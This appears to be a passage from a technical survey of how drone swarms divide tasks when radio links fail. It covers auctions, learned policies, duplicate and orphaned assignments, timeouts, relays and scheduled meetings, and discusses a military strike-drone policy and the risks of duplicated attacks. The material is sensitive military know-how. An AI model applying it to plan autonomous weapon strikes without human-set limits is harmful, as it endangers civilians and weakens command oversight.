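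In the road example, B would predict that A is going to Q and would claim P. A's claim on P would then arrive and win, because A is 4 km from P and B is 6 km away, so B would plan again. If A kept departing from B's predictions, B would leave A out of its planning for a while but still respect A's claims. This correction needs a working link at some point. If B never hears from A, it has only its prediction and flies to P as before.

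Performance Impact is closer to an auction, but a drone takes over a task when doing so would add less distance to its route than the task's current drone would save by dropping it. That saving is called the task's significance. Suppose sites X and Y are 2 km apart, drone A is 5 km from both, and A plans to visit X and then Y, a trip of 7 km. Dropping either site would save A 2 km. Drone B then comes back into radio range, 1 km from X and 3 km from Y. Visiting X would add only 1 km to B's route, so B takes X. Without X, A would fly 5 km to reach Y, while B can reach Y from X in 2 km, so B takes Y as well. The total distance falls from 7 km to 3 km.

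In Performance Impact, a drone that loses a task removes only that task and recalculates the rest, whereas the bundle algorithm would also make it release everything it had added later. The drones must share the owner and significance of each task and the contents of their routes. As in an auction, two drones that hold the same task will both keep it if they can't hear each other.

In the decentralized genetic algorithm, each drone keeps a collection of complete plans for the whole team. It repeatedly combines parts of the better plans, makes random changes and discards the worse results. Lott and Honary used 30 plans and 25 rounds per update, and always kept the two best plans. Drones send each other changed routes, and a drone adopts a received plan if it improves on what it has. Each drone then flies its own route from its best plan. The algorithm can handle goals that suit neither bidding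 nor matching, such as finishing the last task as early as possible. However, it took more than a second of computing in Lott and Honary's ten-task tests, compared with about five milliseconds for the matching method with copies. Because the changes are random, two drones with identical information can also settle on different plans unless they share the same random numbers or exchange routes.

### Learned policies

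Unlike all the methods so far, a learned policy may have no formula for scoring tasks. A neural network takes in the drone's sensor and radio data and outputs the drone's next action. Developers commonly train the network by reinforcement learning. They run many simulated missions, and software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

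Drones can learn to spread out this way because, in training, two drones at one task received less reward than two drones at separate tasks. No drone claims a task or gives it a score, so people have no bids to inspect before or after the flight, and the logs are harder to interpret. People choose the reward, much as they choose a score function. A commander can change a score function between flights, but changing the reward requires retraining the network, unless the designers made the priorities one of its inputs.

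Some learned systems also develop their own messages. In *Enhancing Multi-agent Coordination Through Common Operating Picture Integration*, Yu, Lee and Raghavan (2023) describe these messages as unintelligible to humans, and found that policies trained on them performed poorly when a mission began from positions unlike those in training. They propose that each drone instead build a common picture of the situation from its own observations and the messages it receives.

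### The HG-STR study

*Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned policy for military drones that drew wide press coverage that year. Most of the team works at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The policy is called HG-STR, for heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning. Each drone's software represents teammates, targets and unsearched areas as different kinds of objects and learns which relations between them matter. It also keeps a memory, so the drone can act on where it last saw a target or teammate after losing contact. According to HK01's *中國開發出無人機蜂群作戰｢團滅｣算法 6.6毫秒決策殺傷率達100%*, a drone first chooses whether to search or strike and which target to strike, then how much ammunition to use. The network therefore decides more of the engagement than an auction does, including when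 to attack and how heavily as well as which drone attacks.

IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* reports that in simulation, ten drones found and destroyed every target in a 100 by 100 km area, taking 6.6 milliseconds per decision. DonanımHaber's *Çin'den savaş alanını değiştirebilecek algoritma* says that the drones reached the 100% rate in some scenarios and that the team plans real flight tests next.

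The study's abstract reports a 94% success rate when the drones' radio range is very short, and a completion rate 37.14% better than that of traditional rule-based methods. It doesn't mention the 100% kill rate that HK01 reports. HK01 also gives a 96% success rate, so the 96% is probably the share of missions completed and the 100% the share of targets destroyed. Since 96 is 37.14% more than 70, the rule-based methods probably completed about 70% of their missions. The improvement is large, but its importance depends on how good the rules were.

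Zhang told reporters that older methods take seconds to decide, during which a drone can fly almost 600 m. The abstract compares HG-STR's speed with that of methods that optimize the whole plan. HG-STR's advantage over simple bidding is likely to be much smaller, because MIT's asynchronous auction dealt with a new task in under a tenth of a second, though on a different problem.

DroneXL (2026) argues that a perfect score in a simulator reflects the simulator as much as the software, and that weather, deception, damaged sensors and civilians in view would lower it. A kill rate counts targets destroyed, so it doesn't show whether a swarm would attack civilians. If a simulated area contains only targets, a swarm that attacked everything it found would also score 100%. Neither the abstract nor the press accounts give a rate of attacks on the wrong objects.

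Even a swarm that succeeded in all of 100 simulated missions could have a true failure rate as high as 3% in that simulator. HK01 reports that the policy also worked in larger scenarios than those it trained on, without retraining. This is a good sign, but it only tests a change of scale within the simulation. Short radio range is also a milder test than jamming, because drones that fly close together can still communicate. A real enemy would study the swarm and adapt in ways the simulator's programmers may not have thought of.

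### What a person can check before launch

The methods differ in what they leave for a commander, lawyer or test engineer to examine.

| Method | What a drone needs to know | What it sends | What a person can examine beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Its own position and abilities | Bids and winners | The score formula |
| Full calculation on every drone | Everyone's positions and abilities | Its own position and status | The goal and the planning rule |
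| Distributed Hungarian method | Its own costs | A partial solution | The cost formula and the matching rule |
| Hybrid consensus | Estimates for some teammates | Claims on tasks | The score formula and the rule for dropping predictions |
| Performance Impact | Its own route | Owners, significances and routes | The cost formula |
| Genetic search | Everyone's positions and abilities | Changed routes | The goal, but not which plan the search will find |
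| Learned policy | Its own observations, and often a memory | Often learned signals | The reward, the training scenarios, the test results and the weights |

With a score formula, a person can work out by hand the bid for a particular case, such as a drone with half its fuel and a distant task. With a shared planning rule, they can work out the plan for any set of positions, but they can't know which positions each drone will have on record. They can still find where a wrong record becomes dangerous, which in the road example is at km 6.

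A person can read every weight in a learned policy and still not know what the drone will do, so they have to test it, and each test covers one situation. At some point a small change in position may reverse the policy's choice, but no formula gives that point, so testers find it only if they happen to try cases on either side of it.

Limits outside the network can help, because a person doesn't need to understand the policy to examine a boundary that the autopilot won't cross. Han, Quan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey of systems that use language models to direct drones. They say the models can help with planning and with explaining decisions to operators, but specialized modules still have to guarantee that a plan is physically possible. They list accountability among the open problems.

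An auction may be no easier to check, because its score function can itself be a trained network. A person could still read the bids the drones announce, but nobody could work out in advance why one drone would outbid another.

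## Duplicate, conflicting and orphaned assignments

Missing messages can disrupt how a swarm divides its work in three ways. Two drones may pursue a task meant for one (a duplicate assignment). A task may have no drone at all (an orphaned task), often because each drone lists another as the winner. When separated groups meet again with conflicting records, a task can pass back and forth between drones that keep changing course. Fixing one of these faults often causes another.

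### Two drones on one task

Duplicate assignments often occur when one drone's claim doesn't reach another. In the earlier auction, A and B both went for task 1 because their link had failed and each had the highest bid it had heard of. A network partition causes the same problem between whole groups. If a swarm splits in half before dividing ten tasks, and each half has enough drones, each half will assign all ten.

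Later in the mission, lost completion reports also cause duplicates. In Lott and Honary's simulations, a robot crosses a target off its list when it gets there itself or receives a message that another robot is there. If it misses that message, it may repeat the other robot's visit.

Sending such a report only once is therefore risky. In *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), a method for drones with short-range radios, each drone keeps a list of the tasks it has recorded as finished and sends the whole list whenever it broadcasts. Drones that meet combine their lists, so B can learn about the visit from A at a later meeting, or from any drone that has met A since. But the drones never remove an entry, so if one wrongly records a task as finished, the mistake spreads in the same way, and every drone that receives the entry will leave the task alone.

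### A task with no drone

If there are as many drones as targets and each drone takes one, every duplicate leaves another target uncovered. *Target assignment for robotic networks* (2007) uses this to prove that a swarm can correct duplicate assignments on its own. Two drones with the same target eventually come into contact, and one moves on to the next target that may be free. As long as some target is uncovered, another has more than one drone, so these meetings continue until every target has exactly one drone. The proof assumes that a covered target stays covered, which is not true if an enemy can shoot drones down.

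The auction rules described earlier don't deal with that case either. Suppose drone A wins task 1 with a bid of 10 and crashes on the way. Its bid remains on every list, because drone B's bid of 9 is too low to replace it and the rules for comparing lists don't clear a bid when the bidder stops transmitting. All the lists match, so the swarm has reached consensus on a plan that leaves task 1 undone. A drone that could bid more than 10 would still take the task, so the orphaned tasks are mostly those that the lost drone was best placed to do.

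Tasks can also be orphaned when every drone is intact. When a drone in the bundle algorithm loses a task, it also releases the tasks it added afterward. Other drones may miss the message withdrawing its bids and keep treating the released tasks as taken. Resending the lists fixes this because the drone that withdrew can still send the correction.

### Waiting or taking over

A timeout can free the task of a drone that wins it and then goes silent. Each drone regularly reports that it is still on its task. If a set number of reports fail to arrive, the other drones delete the silent drone's bids and reopen the bidding. But reports also stop when a drone is intact and only its link has failed.

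Suppose drones report every 10 seconds over links that lose 30% of messages. The table shows the probability of losing a given number of consecutive reports from a working drone. The bursty case uses the Gilbert–Elliott link described earlier.

| Missed reports in a row | Silence | Chance with independent loss | Chance with bursty loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 s | 0.8% | 19% |
| 10 | 100 s | 0.0006% | 7.7% |
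| 24 | 240 s | Practically zero | 0.9% |

A 40-second timeout looks safe if message losses are independent. If losses come in bursts, the risk of wrongly presuming that a drone has crashed falls below 1% only after four minutes of silence. During that wait, the tasks of a drone that has crashed stay orphaned. If the swarm has split permanently, the silence outlasts any timeout, and a group that takes over the other's tasks duplicates every task the other is still doing.

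Choosing a timeout therefore means weighing one fault against the other. Let $q$ be the probability that the silent drone is out of action, $O$ the cost of leaving the task undone and $D$ the cost of doing it twice. Taking over is better when

$$qO > (1-q)D , \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{D}{D+O} .$$

If missing a photograph is 10 times as bad as wasting a flight, a drone should take over once the chance that its teammate has gone exceeds about 9%. If doing the task twice is three times as bad as leaving it undone, the chance has to exceed 75%. Software can estimate this chance, $q$, from the length of the silence, but people have to decide how bad an orphaned task ($O$) and a duplicated task ($D$) are.

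No exchange of messages can remove this choice, because of the two-generals problem. Two generals camped on opposite hills will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley. The first general proposes attacking at dawn but can't rely on the plan without a reply. The second replies but can't tell whether the reply arrived. Every further confirmation could also be lost, leaving its sender with the same doubt.

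No finite exchange is enough. Suppose one were, and take the shortest that always works. The enemy might capture the last messenger. The general who sent that messenger can't tell whether the message arrived, so he will attack either way. The other general must then attack even without the message, or the plan would fail. The exchange therefore works without its last message, so it wasn't the shortest.

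A handover between drones works the same way. Suppose A is low on fuel and sends B a request to take over its task. If A drops the task as soon as it sends the request, a lost request leaves the task orphaned. If A keeps the task until B confirms, a lost confirmation leaves both drones on it. Repeating messages makes failure rare, but the designer still chooses whether the remaining failures orphan tasks or duplicate them.

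A group that is completely cut off receives the same information whether the rest of the swarm is doing a task or has crashed, so any fixed rule makes it act the same way in both cases. It risks a duplicate if it takes the task and an orphan if it waits. Liu and Zhang acknowledge the problem of duplicates, noting that groups which never regain contact can't settle a conflict over a task.

Designers can limit the wait by setting it before launch. A's claim could expire at 10:15, after which A must abandon the task and any other drone may take it. If the clocks match, two drones never hold the task at the same time, even if they never communicate again. But B must still check on arrival whether A already finished the task, say at 10:10. A headwind might also delay A so much that it has to turn back just short of its task.

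### How often agreement fails

Lott and Honary recount years of tests of these methods on poor links. In 2020 Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge showed that lossy links can degrade the assignments that auctions produce. The same year, Nayak and colleagues compared five methods, running 50 random trials for each main condition. The asynchronous bundle algorithm, ACBBA, generally kept the longest route shorter than the other methods did, while Performance Impact and the hybrid method HIPC looked better when sending fewer messages mattered. Other researchers had already found both duplicate and orphaned assignments when they ran ACBBA on lossy networks.

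Lott and Honary's own study is much larger. They simulated four robots visiting ten known targets on a 19-by-19 grid, using six methods, 500 layouts and 25 radio conditions, one perfect and 24 degraded. The core experiment had 112,500 runs. Each mission ended when the robots had visited every target, and no robot broke down, so the runs didn't include targets orphaned when a drone is destroyed.

With settings chosen to reduce the team's total travel, robots running Performance Impact made an average of 3.4 repeat visits per mission under degraded communications, compared with about 1.3 for HIPC and 1.2 for the genetic algorithm. Under those conditions, total travel averaged 105.9 steps for Performance Impact and 67.0 for HIPC. With perfect communications, Performance Impact averaged 62.5 steps.

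In a separate test, the robots stayed still and had up to 500 rounds of messages to settle which robot would visit each target. An allocation counted as complete if every target appeared exactly once across the robots' routes. It counted as stable if it was the same at three checks in a row and for ten more rounds after that. The test left out the single-task auction, which never assigns all ten targets at once. The table gives the results out of 100 attempts, with perfect radio and with each message independently having a 50% chance of being lost.

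| Method | Complete, no loss | Stable, no loss | Complete, 50% loss | Stable, 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hungarian matching with copies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ACBBA | 100 | 98 | 35 | 9 |
| Performance Impact | 97 | 70 | 18 | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 100 | 100 | 5 | 4 |

Hungarian matching scored perfectly in the stationary test because every robot already had the same list of targets and starting positions, and no robot moved, so all of them calculated the same plan without any allocation messages. The score therefore isn't evidence that the method resists jamming. In the moving missions, where robots learned each other's positions by radio, Hungarian matching made 1.7 repeat visits per mission, compared with 1.35 for HIPC and for the genetic algorithm under comparable settings. HIPC's perfect score in the stationary test probably has a similar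 cause, since its robots predict each other's choices from shared information.

The poor scores for ACBBA are more surprising, because over 500 rounds a link that loses half its messages should deliver anything the robots keep repeating. But in this version of ACBBA, robots send only the records that have changed, a weakness it shares with the event-driven algorithm described earlier. If they had kept repeating their full lists, ACBBA would probably have scored higher. The genetic algorithm sends whole plans in fragments, and a robot can't use a plan unless every fragment arrives. If a plan took four fragments, only one plan in sixteen would get through at a 50% loss rate.

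Lost messages also do more harm when robots plan far ahead. A companion paper, *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026), varied the maximum number of tasks a robot could hold from one to twelve. With perfect radio, total travel was lowest at twelve, which in a ten-target mission means no limit. When the links lost 25% of messages, ACBBA and Performance Impact did best with a limit of two. With a limit of twelve, robots running ACBBA travelled 14.4% further in total, and their longest single route was 30% longer. Lott and Honary suggest this is because longer bundles can leave more outdated claims unresolved. HIPC still did best with long bundles. With any of these methods, a drone with a long bundle would also leave more orphaned tasks if it crashed, though the simulations didn't test this.

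Records can also go out of date even when every message arrives. In *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, Lott and Honary (2026) ran missions in which new tasks kept appearing and the time a robot spent computing delayed its next action. Of 750 ACBBA missions, 59 stalled and never finished. When they set the computing time to zero, all 750 finished.

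### When separated groups meet again

When a partition ends, each group of drones has its own plan. The drones compare bids, and the losers change course. Bids normally depend on where the drones are now, not on how far they have already flown. Suppose drone A has flown 6 km towards a site and has 4 km to go when it meets drone B, which is 3.9 km from the site. B wins by 100 m, and A has wasted 6 km. If B then adds a nearby task that lengthens its route to the site to 4.3 km, and the drones recalculate their bids in flight, A may win the site back.

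In the bundle algorithm, other drones also bid on the tasks that an outbid drone releases, which can force them to change their own bundles. The proof that the bidding ends assumes that scores stay fixed while the drones negotiate, but the scores keep changing in flight.

Liu and Zhang simulated such missions in a 10 by 10 km disaster area. Ten drones, half carrying medicine and half food, had 30 tasks with deadlines of up to 20 minutes. Their radios reached 250 m, and drones met about 15 times in a typical mission, for a median of 12 seconds. Every drone had the positions and deadlines of all tasks from the start. The table shows averages over 30 random set-ups. Wasted distance is the distance flown that reassignment made useless, so it is zero by definition for drones that never replan.

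| Method | Radio range | Share of reachable tasks completed | Wasted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle bidding once, before departure | 250 m | 0.59 | 0 |
| Bundle bidding, rerun in flight | 250 m | 0.71 | 55 km |
| Performance Impact, rerun in flight | 250 m | 0.73 | 48 km |
| Fixed territories | 250 m | 0.72 | 77 km |
| CC-OPI | 250 m | 0.79 | 45 km |
| Bundle bidding once, before departure | Unlimited | 0.82 | 0 |

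The drones in the first row could bid only over links that existed at the start, and there were usually none, so their score of 0.59 is roughly what drones achieve when each picks its own tasks without coordination. Rerunning the same bidding in flight accounts for more than half of the improvement from 0.59 to 0.79, and CC-OPI's own rules account for the rest.

Bundle bidding rerun in flight was very unstable. Tasks changed owner a median of 660 times per mission, and 3,186 times in the worst run, against a median of 19 for CC-OPI. Liu and Zhang warn that the counts aren't directly comparable, because when a drone loses a task, every other task it releases as a result also counts as a transfer. Wasted distance is a better guide, and it differed less, at 55 km for bundle bidding against 45 km for CC-OPI. Many of the transfers probably involved tasks that no drone had yet set off for. When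 the simulated links lost 10% of messages, the median fell from 660 to 113 and the drones completed slightly more tasks, because the losses interrupted the repeated transfers.

CC-OPI reduces this instability with a locking rule. A drone within 50 m of its task, or already working on it, keeps the task whatever the other drones bid. The drones fly 50 m in one to two seconds. When Liu and Zhang added the lock, messages per completed task fell from about 100 to 52, and completion rose by 1.2 percentage points.

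A locality rule makes conflicts less likely in the first place. Each drone multiplies the cost of taking on a task by

$$\mu = 1 + 10\,\frac{d}{D_{map}} ,$$

where $d$ is the distance from the task to the drone's starting point and $D_{map}$ is the diagonal of the map, about 14.1 km. A task 1.4 km from the starting point counts as twice as costly, and one 7 km away as six times as costly. Drones that start in different places therefore tend to stay in different areas without exchanging any messages. The rule uses the starting point rather than the drone's current position because otherwise a drone's territory would move with it. It depends on the drones starting well spread out, and Liu and Zhang didn't test a swarm launched from one spot.

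Tasks in remote corners might then go unassigned, so CC-OPI makes an exception. Drones ignore the locality rule for any task that no drone has taken and that has less than 700 seconds left before its deadline. All the drones flag the task at the same moment, provided their clocks agree. In an easier set of missions, switching this exception off cut completions by 3.6% but also cut the total distance flown by 15.6%.

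Drones take over tasks more freely under the fixed-territories method. Each task belongs to the nearest suitable drone at the start, but an idle drone may take over any task close to its deadline without negotiating with the owner. This method wasted more distance than any other in the table, partly because the idle drones duplicated work that the owners were still doing.

CC-OPI's exception covers only tasks that no drone has claimed or that the holder has announced it is giving up. A crashed drone makes no such announcement, so its tasks would stay assigned to it unless another drone could beat its recorded score, as in the auction. Liu and Zhang did not simulate crashes and leave them to future work.

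The short radio range lowered CC-OPI's completion rate by about nine points, from 0.88 with unlimited range to 0.79. Fully connected bidding reached 0.82, but those drones bid once and never replanned. CC-OPI completed almost as many tasks when the links lost half of all messages, which Liu and Zhang attribute to its design. But with 15 short meetings per mission there were few messages to lose, and cutting the range from 250 m to 75 m made almost no difference either. The locality rule, and drones finding on arrival that a task was already done, probably account for most of its performance.

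Liu and Zhang also prove that CC-OPI can't keep reassigning tasks forever. The proof relies partly on the fact that missions end, and with these settings it allows about 45,000 rounds of replanning. The measured median of 19 transfers is much better evidence that the method is stable.

### When the task is an attack

In these simulations, a duplicate assignment wastes a trip, but with weapons it may kill people. The law on proportionality requires a commander to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, and that judgement may have covered only one weapon. An unplanned second weapon adds to the expected harm, usually for little extra military benefit. If each weapon succeeds 90% of the time, a second raises the chance of success from 90% to 99%, a tenth of what the first contributed, but it can endanger bystanders just as much. It may endanger more people if some have come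 to help the wounded.

A timeout can also lead to a strike on old information. If a drone takes over a target after four minutes of silence, its last known position for the target is at least four minutes old, and a vehicle moving at 40 km/h covers almost 2.7 km in that time. Soldiers may also have surrendered, or a bus may have stopped beside the vehicle, and such changes matter more than the target's movement. A drone that is cut off won't have received any order to cancel the attack.

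CC-OPI's way of settling duplicates works less well for attack drones than for supply drones. A supply drone that arrives second finds the job done and leaves. An attack drone would have to recognise from its camera that a vehicle is already out of action, and it may strike again if the damage isn't visible. The locking rule has a similar problem. Two drones can lock onto the same task, and each then continues regardless of the messages it receives. If they are attack drones arriving a second apart, both would probably hit.

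Planners can choose in advance, for each task, whether they would rather risk duplicating it or missing it. For a search, they might let any drone repeat a task whose assigned drone has stopped communicating. For an attack near civilians, they might allow only the drone first assigned the target to strike it and, if that drone disappears, leave the target alone until a person reassigns it. Under heavy jamming, that rule would leave many targets unattacked. Against an incoming missile over open sea, duplication is the better risk, because a second interceptor does little harm and a missed missile may sink a ship. A swarm can't determine from its own messages how serious each error would be, so people have to set that before launch.

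## Relays and planned meetings that keep a swarm in contact

Most of these faults start when one drone can't receive another's messages. A swarm can prevent some of these faults by devoting drones or flying time to staying in contact. It can keep its network connected throughout the mission, or let the drones separate and schedule meetings to exchange records. The drones in Liu and Zhang's 250 m simulations relied on chance encounters instead, so no drone could predict when it would next receive a message from another.

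### What a chain of relays costs

A relay is a drone that passes messages between two others that are too far apart to communicate directly. Suppose the radio range is 250 m and a drone has to work 1 km from its base. Its messages need four hops of 250 m, so three relays have to hover in between. In a swarm of ten, that leaves seven drones for other work, including the one at the far end. A second site 1 km away in the opposite direction would take three more relays and leave four. For a distance $d$ and a range $r$, the smallest number of relays is

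$$N = \left\lceil \frac{d}{r} \right\rceil - 1 ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In practice the number is higher, because drones hovering exactly 250 m apart would lose contact in the first gust. If they stay within 200 m of each other, the 1 km chain needs four relays.

Longer chains are also less reliable. If each link loses 5% of messages and no drone resends them, four links lose about 19%. If each of three relays has a 10% chance of crashing during the mission, there is a 27% chance that at least one crashes, which cuts off the drone at the end.

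Extra links give messages other routes, but they can also limit how many drones use the same channel at once. In the simulations in *Optimization of Flying Ad Hoc Network Topology and Collaborative Path Planning* (2025), few drones could share a channel when transmitting at full power, because they had so many neighbours. Two methods that kept fewer links left some drones with so few neighbours that the failure of a single drone could disconnect the network.

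### Measuring how well a network holds together

Algebraic connectivity measures how hard a network is to pull apart. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, of a matrix with each drone's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two drones share a link. An equivalent definition is easier to picture:

$$\lambda_2 = \min_{x} \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in E} (x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i x_i = 0 .$$

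Suppose each drone $i$ has a number $x_i$, and the numbers add up to zero but are not all zero. $\lambda_2$ is the smallest possible value of the sum of the squared differences across the links in $E$, divided by the sum of the squares of the numbers. If the swarm has split in two, every drone in one group can have the same positive number and every drone in the other the same negative number. No link then joins two different numbers, so $\lambda_2$ is zero. In a connected network, at least one link must join different numbers, so $\lambda_2$ is above zero.

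The base, the three relays and the distant drone in the example form a line of five. The table compares that line with other ways of linking five members.

| Network of five | $\lambda_2$ | Effect of losing one member |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.38 | Losing any of the middle three splits it |
| Star, with four members linked only to a hub | 1 | Losing the hub isolates all the others |
| Ring | 1.38 | The rest stay connected |
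| Every pair linked | 5 | The rest stay connected |

Algebraic connectivity also affects how fast drones agree on an estimate, such as a target's position. If each drone keeps adjusting its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates, their disagreement shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_2 t}$. By this measure, drones in the ring agree more than three times as fast as those in the line.

Instead of adding relays, a planner can restrict the drones' routes. *Graph Theoretic Connectivity Control of Mobile Robot Networks* (2011) surveys methods that control which links exist by moving the robots. One method forbids any move that would take $\lambda_2$ below a set minimum. A drone whose task is too far out then has to stop short until others move up behind it.

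Kantaros, Guo and Zavlanos (2017) argue in *Temporal Logic Task Planning and Intermittent Connectivity Control of Mobile Robot Networks* that radio conditions are too uncertain to guarantee constant connectivity, and that requiring it often prevents robots from doing their tasks. Liu and Zhang add that constant connectivity turns capable rescue drones into mobile relays. Even in a single line at full range, their ten drones would have reached only 2.5 km into an area 10 km across. By contrast, *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) calls continuous communication key when a human operator has to be in the loop.

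### Relays as tasks that drones bid on

Someone has to decide which drones become relays, and this is itself a task allocation problem. Ponda, Huber and colleagues (2011), in *Avoid communication outages in decentralized planning*, extended the bundle algorithm to deal with it. Kopeikin, Ponda and colleagues, in *Multi-UAV Network Control through Dynamic Task Allocation*, describe a later version, called CBBA with Relays:

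1. The drones divide the tasks with the ordinary bundle algorithm.
2. They use the locations and planned times of those tasks to predict which links will exist when each task is under way.
3. If a task would be out of contact, the software adds relay tasks at evenly spaced points along the route its messages would take.
4. The drones bid again, and any with time to spare can win the relay tasks.
5. The software deletes relay tasks that no drone took. A drone that had won a task depending on them may not bid for it again.

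The last step is needed because a distant task and its relays have no value without each other. The ordinary bundle algorithm can't handle tasks that make each other more valuable, so this version checks after the bidding whether each task has all the support it needs. Drones can't bid again for tasks that failed the check, so the process eventually ends.

If there aren't enough relays to reach every distant task, the software chooses by value per relay. A task worth 90 that needs three relays scores 30 per relay, while a task worth 50 that needs one scores 50, so the software reconnects the task worth 50 first. The published formula for the number of relays rounds $d/r$ up without subtracting one, which gives four for the 1 km example. The extra relay may be a deliberate margin, or the formula may count links instead of relays.

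In *Real-time dynamic planning to maintain network connectivity* (2011), Ponda, Johnson and colleagues flew three drones that had to observe sites beyond radio range of their base. The drones planned their relays in real time and performed better than with the ordinary bundle algorithm.

Staying within range isn't always enough, because several drones may send video over the same link. Kopeikin and colleagues simulated teams of 2 to 10 drones, with 30 trials for each setting, and made tasks more valuable the further they were from the base. Teams that planned only to stay within range took on more tasks, and more valuable ones, than teams that also predicted the traffic on each link. But with ten drones, the range-only teams' network supported the required data rate only 38.6% of the time on average. The teams that predicted traffic had that support at least 98.4% of the time.

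Kopeikin and colleagues then flew three quadrotors outdoors. Headwinds made a drone late for its task three times. Each time, the late drone was still sending data when other drones began tasks planned to start after it finished, and a link became overloaded. The researchers suggest planning with slower speeds, leaving time between tasks, or having a late drone abandon its task. Abandoning the task would protect the network but leave it without a drone to do it.

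Those flights used a simulated radio network, and tests with real radios have mostly covered smaller parts of the problem. The drones in *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2025) share their positions over 2.4 GHz radios that relay each other's messages and adapt when a drone joins or leaves. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) reports measurements from a drone that kept cellular, satellite and drone-to-drone links open at once. A second drone in the air could act as a relay if the first flew beyond the ground station's range.

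*An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes Team CoSTAR's difficulties in an underground robot competition. The team's ground robots dropped radios behind them as relays, but these were far too large and heavy for the drones. The team found lighter radios late in its preparations and kept them on a separate network, because a software fault or extra traffic from the drones might have disrupted communication for every other robot. By then it had designed the drones assuming they would have no contact far from the starting area.

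### Accepting gaps and scheduling meetings

One messenger can replace a chain of relays if the operator can accept older information. Suppose a drone works 1 km from the base, and a messenger flies back and forth at 25 m/s between a point 250 m from the drone and a point 250 m from the base. Each leg is 500 m and takes 20 seconds. If something happens just after the messenger leaves the working drone, the messenger takes 40 seconds to return and another 20 seconds to get the news to the base. The table gives the same calculation for longer distances.

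| Distance from base | Relays for constant contact | Longest delay with one messenger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3 | 1 minute |
| 2.5 km | 9 | 4 minutes |
| 5 km | 19 | 9 minutes |

If the drones all meet at a fixed interval instead, their information about each other can be as old as that interval. Meetings also take time away from their tasks. If the drones meet every ten minutes and each meeting requires a 3 km detour at 25 m/s, every drone spends two minutes in ten on the detour. For ten drones, that adds up to the work of two drones, compared with three for the relay chain. Meeting every five minutes would halve the maximum age of the information but take up the work of four drones.

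*Multi-Robot Coordination with Periodic Connectivity* (Hollinger and Singh, 2010) presents a planning method in which robots spread out to search but must reconnect their network at a fixed interval. In simulation and with real robots, the method performed significantly better than one that kept the robots connected all the time. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of robots. Their 2012 paper, *Multirobot Coordination With Periodic Connectivity*, also proves limits on how closely planning methods can be guaranteed to approach the best plan under such constraints.

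A swarm can share information without all its members meeting at once. Kantaros and colleagues have small groups of robots meet at different places, with enough shared members to carry information from one group to the next. They simulated 12 robots in 12 groups of two to four, with each robot repeating a four-slot schedule. Robots 1, 2 and 9 meet in the first slot, and robots 1 and 3 meet in the second. Robots 9 and 3 never meet, but robot 1 can pass news from 9 to 3. Robot 4 carries news from 3 to 9, meeting 3 in the first slot and 9 in the third.

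Robots wait at a meeting point until everyone in the group has arrived. This could cause a deadlock, in which robot A waits for B at one place, B waits for C at another and C waits for A at a third. Kantaros and colleagues prevent this by making all the schedules follow a consistent order. No robot may skip a meeting, so no robot due at the earliest unfinished meeting can be waiting at a later one. Everyone due there can therefore arrive, so the robots cannot all be stuck.

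The proof assumes that every robot eventually arrives. If one crashes, its group waits forever, and the delay spreads to every group that shares a member with it. A swarm that may lose drones therefore needs a time limit on waiting, but then it again cannot tell a late drone from a crashed one. Each time a group met, it also needed three to four and a half minutes of computing on a 2.2 GHz machine to choose its next meeting point.

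Software can reschedule a meeting when one side is late, if it knows about the delay. In outdoor tests with a drone and a ground vehicle, *Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) used a central computer to set a new meeting point after either vehicle reported a problem. Both vehicles needed a working link to that computer. Without one, drones would have to follow a plan agreed beforehand for how long to wait and where to go next.

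*Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) presents MACE, which schedules times for communication but doesn't require robots to attend. At each scheduled time, a robot estimates how much effort it would take to get back in contact, based on where it has communicated before, and tries only if the effort is low. Robots exchange information more often this way than through chance encounters, with little loss of efficiency. But getting back in contact usually takes the most effort for the robots that have gone furthest away, so those that skip meetings are likely to include the ones with the oldest information.

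### What contact with a person is worth

Relays and meetings also carry new orders, approvals and recalls. A planner that counts only completed tasks undervalues them, because its score does not rise when a drone flies to a meeting and learns that nothing has changed or that it should stop.

Suppose a drone can either photograph a site worth 8 or go to a meeting. Let $q$ be the chance that its orders have changed since it last heard, and $C$ the harm it would do by carrying out the old ones. If the meeting would correct them in time, it is worth

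$$V = qC .$$

With a 5% chance of a change and a harm of 200, the meeting is worth 10, and the drone should skip the photograph. If following the old order would only waste a flight, a harm of 20, the meeting is worth 1. For a drone on its way to attack, the harm $C$ may include the deaths of people whom its commander has since decided not to attack. Software can't derive a value for $C$ from the mission, so people have to supply it.

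Liu and Zhang's planner first tries to assign as many tasks as possible, then to reach them early. It gives no weight to contact with a person. Kopeikin and colleagues come closer to rewarding contact, because their planner counts a task's reward only while the task's data can reach the base. They treat command messages as a constraint instead. If the predicted error rate between a drone and the base is too high, the plan must add relays or drop the task.

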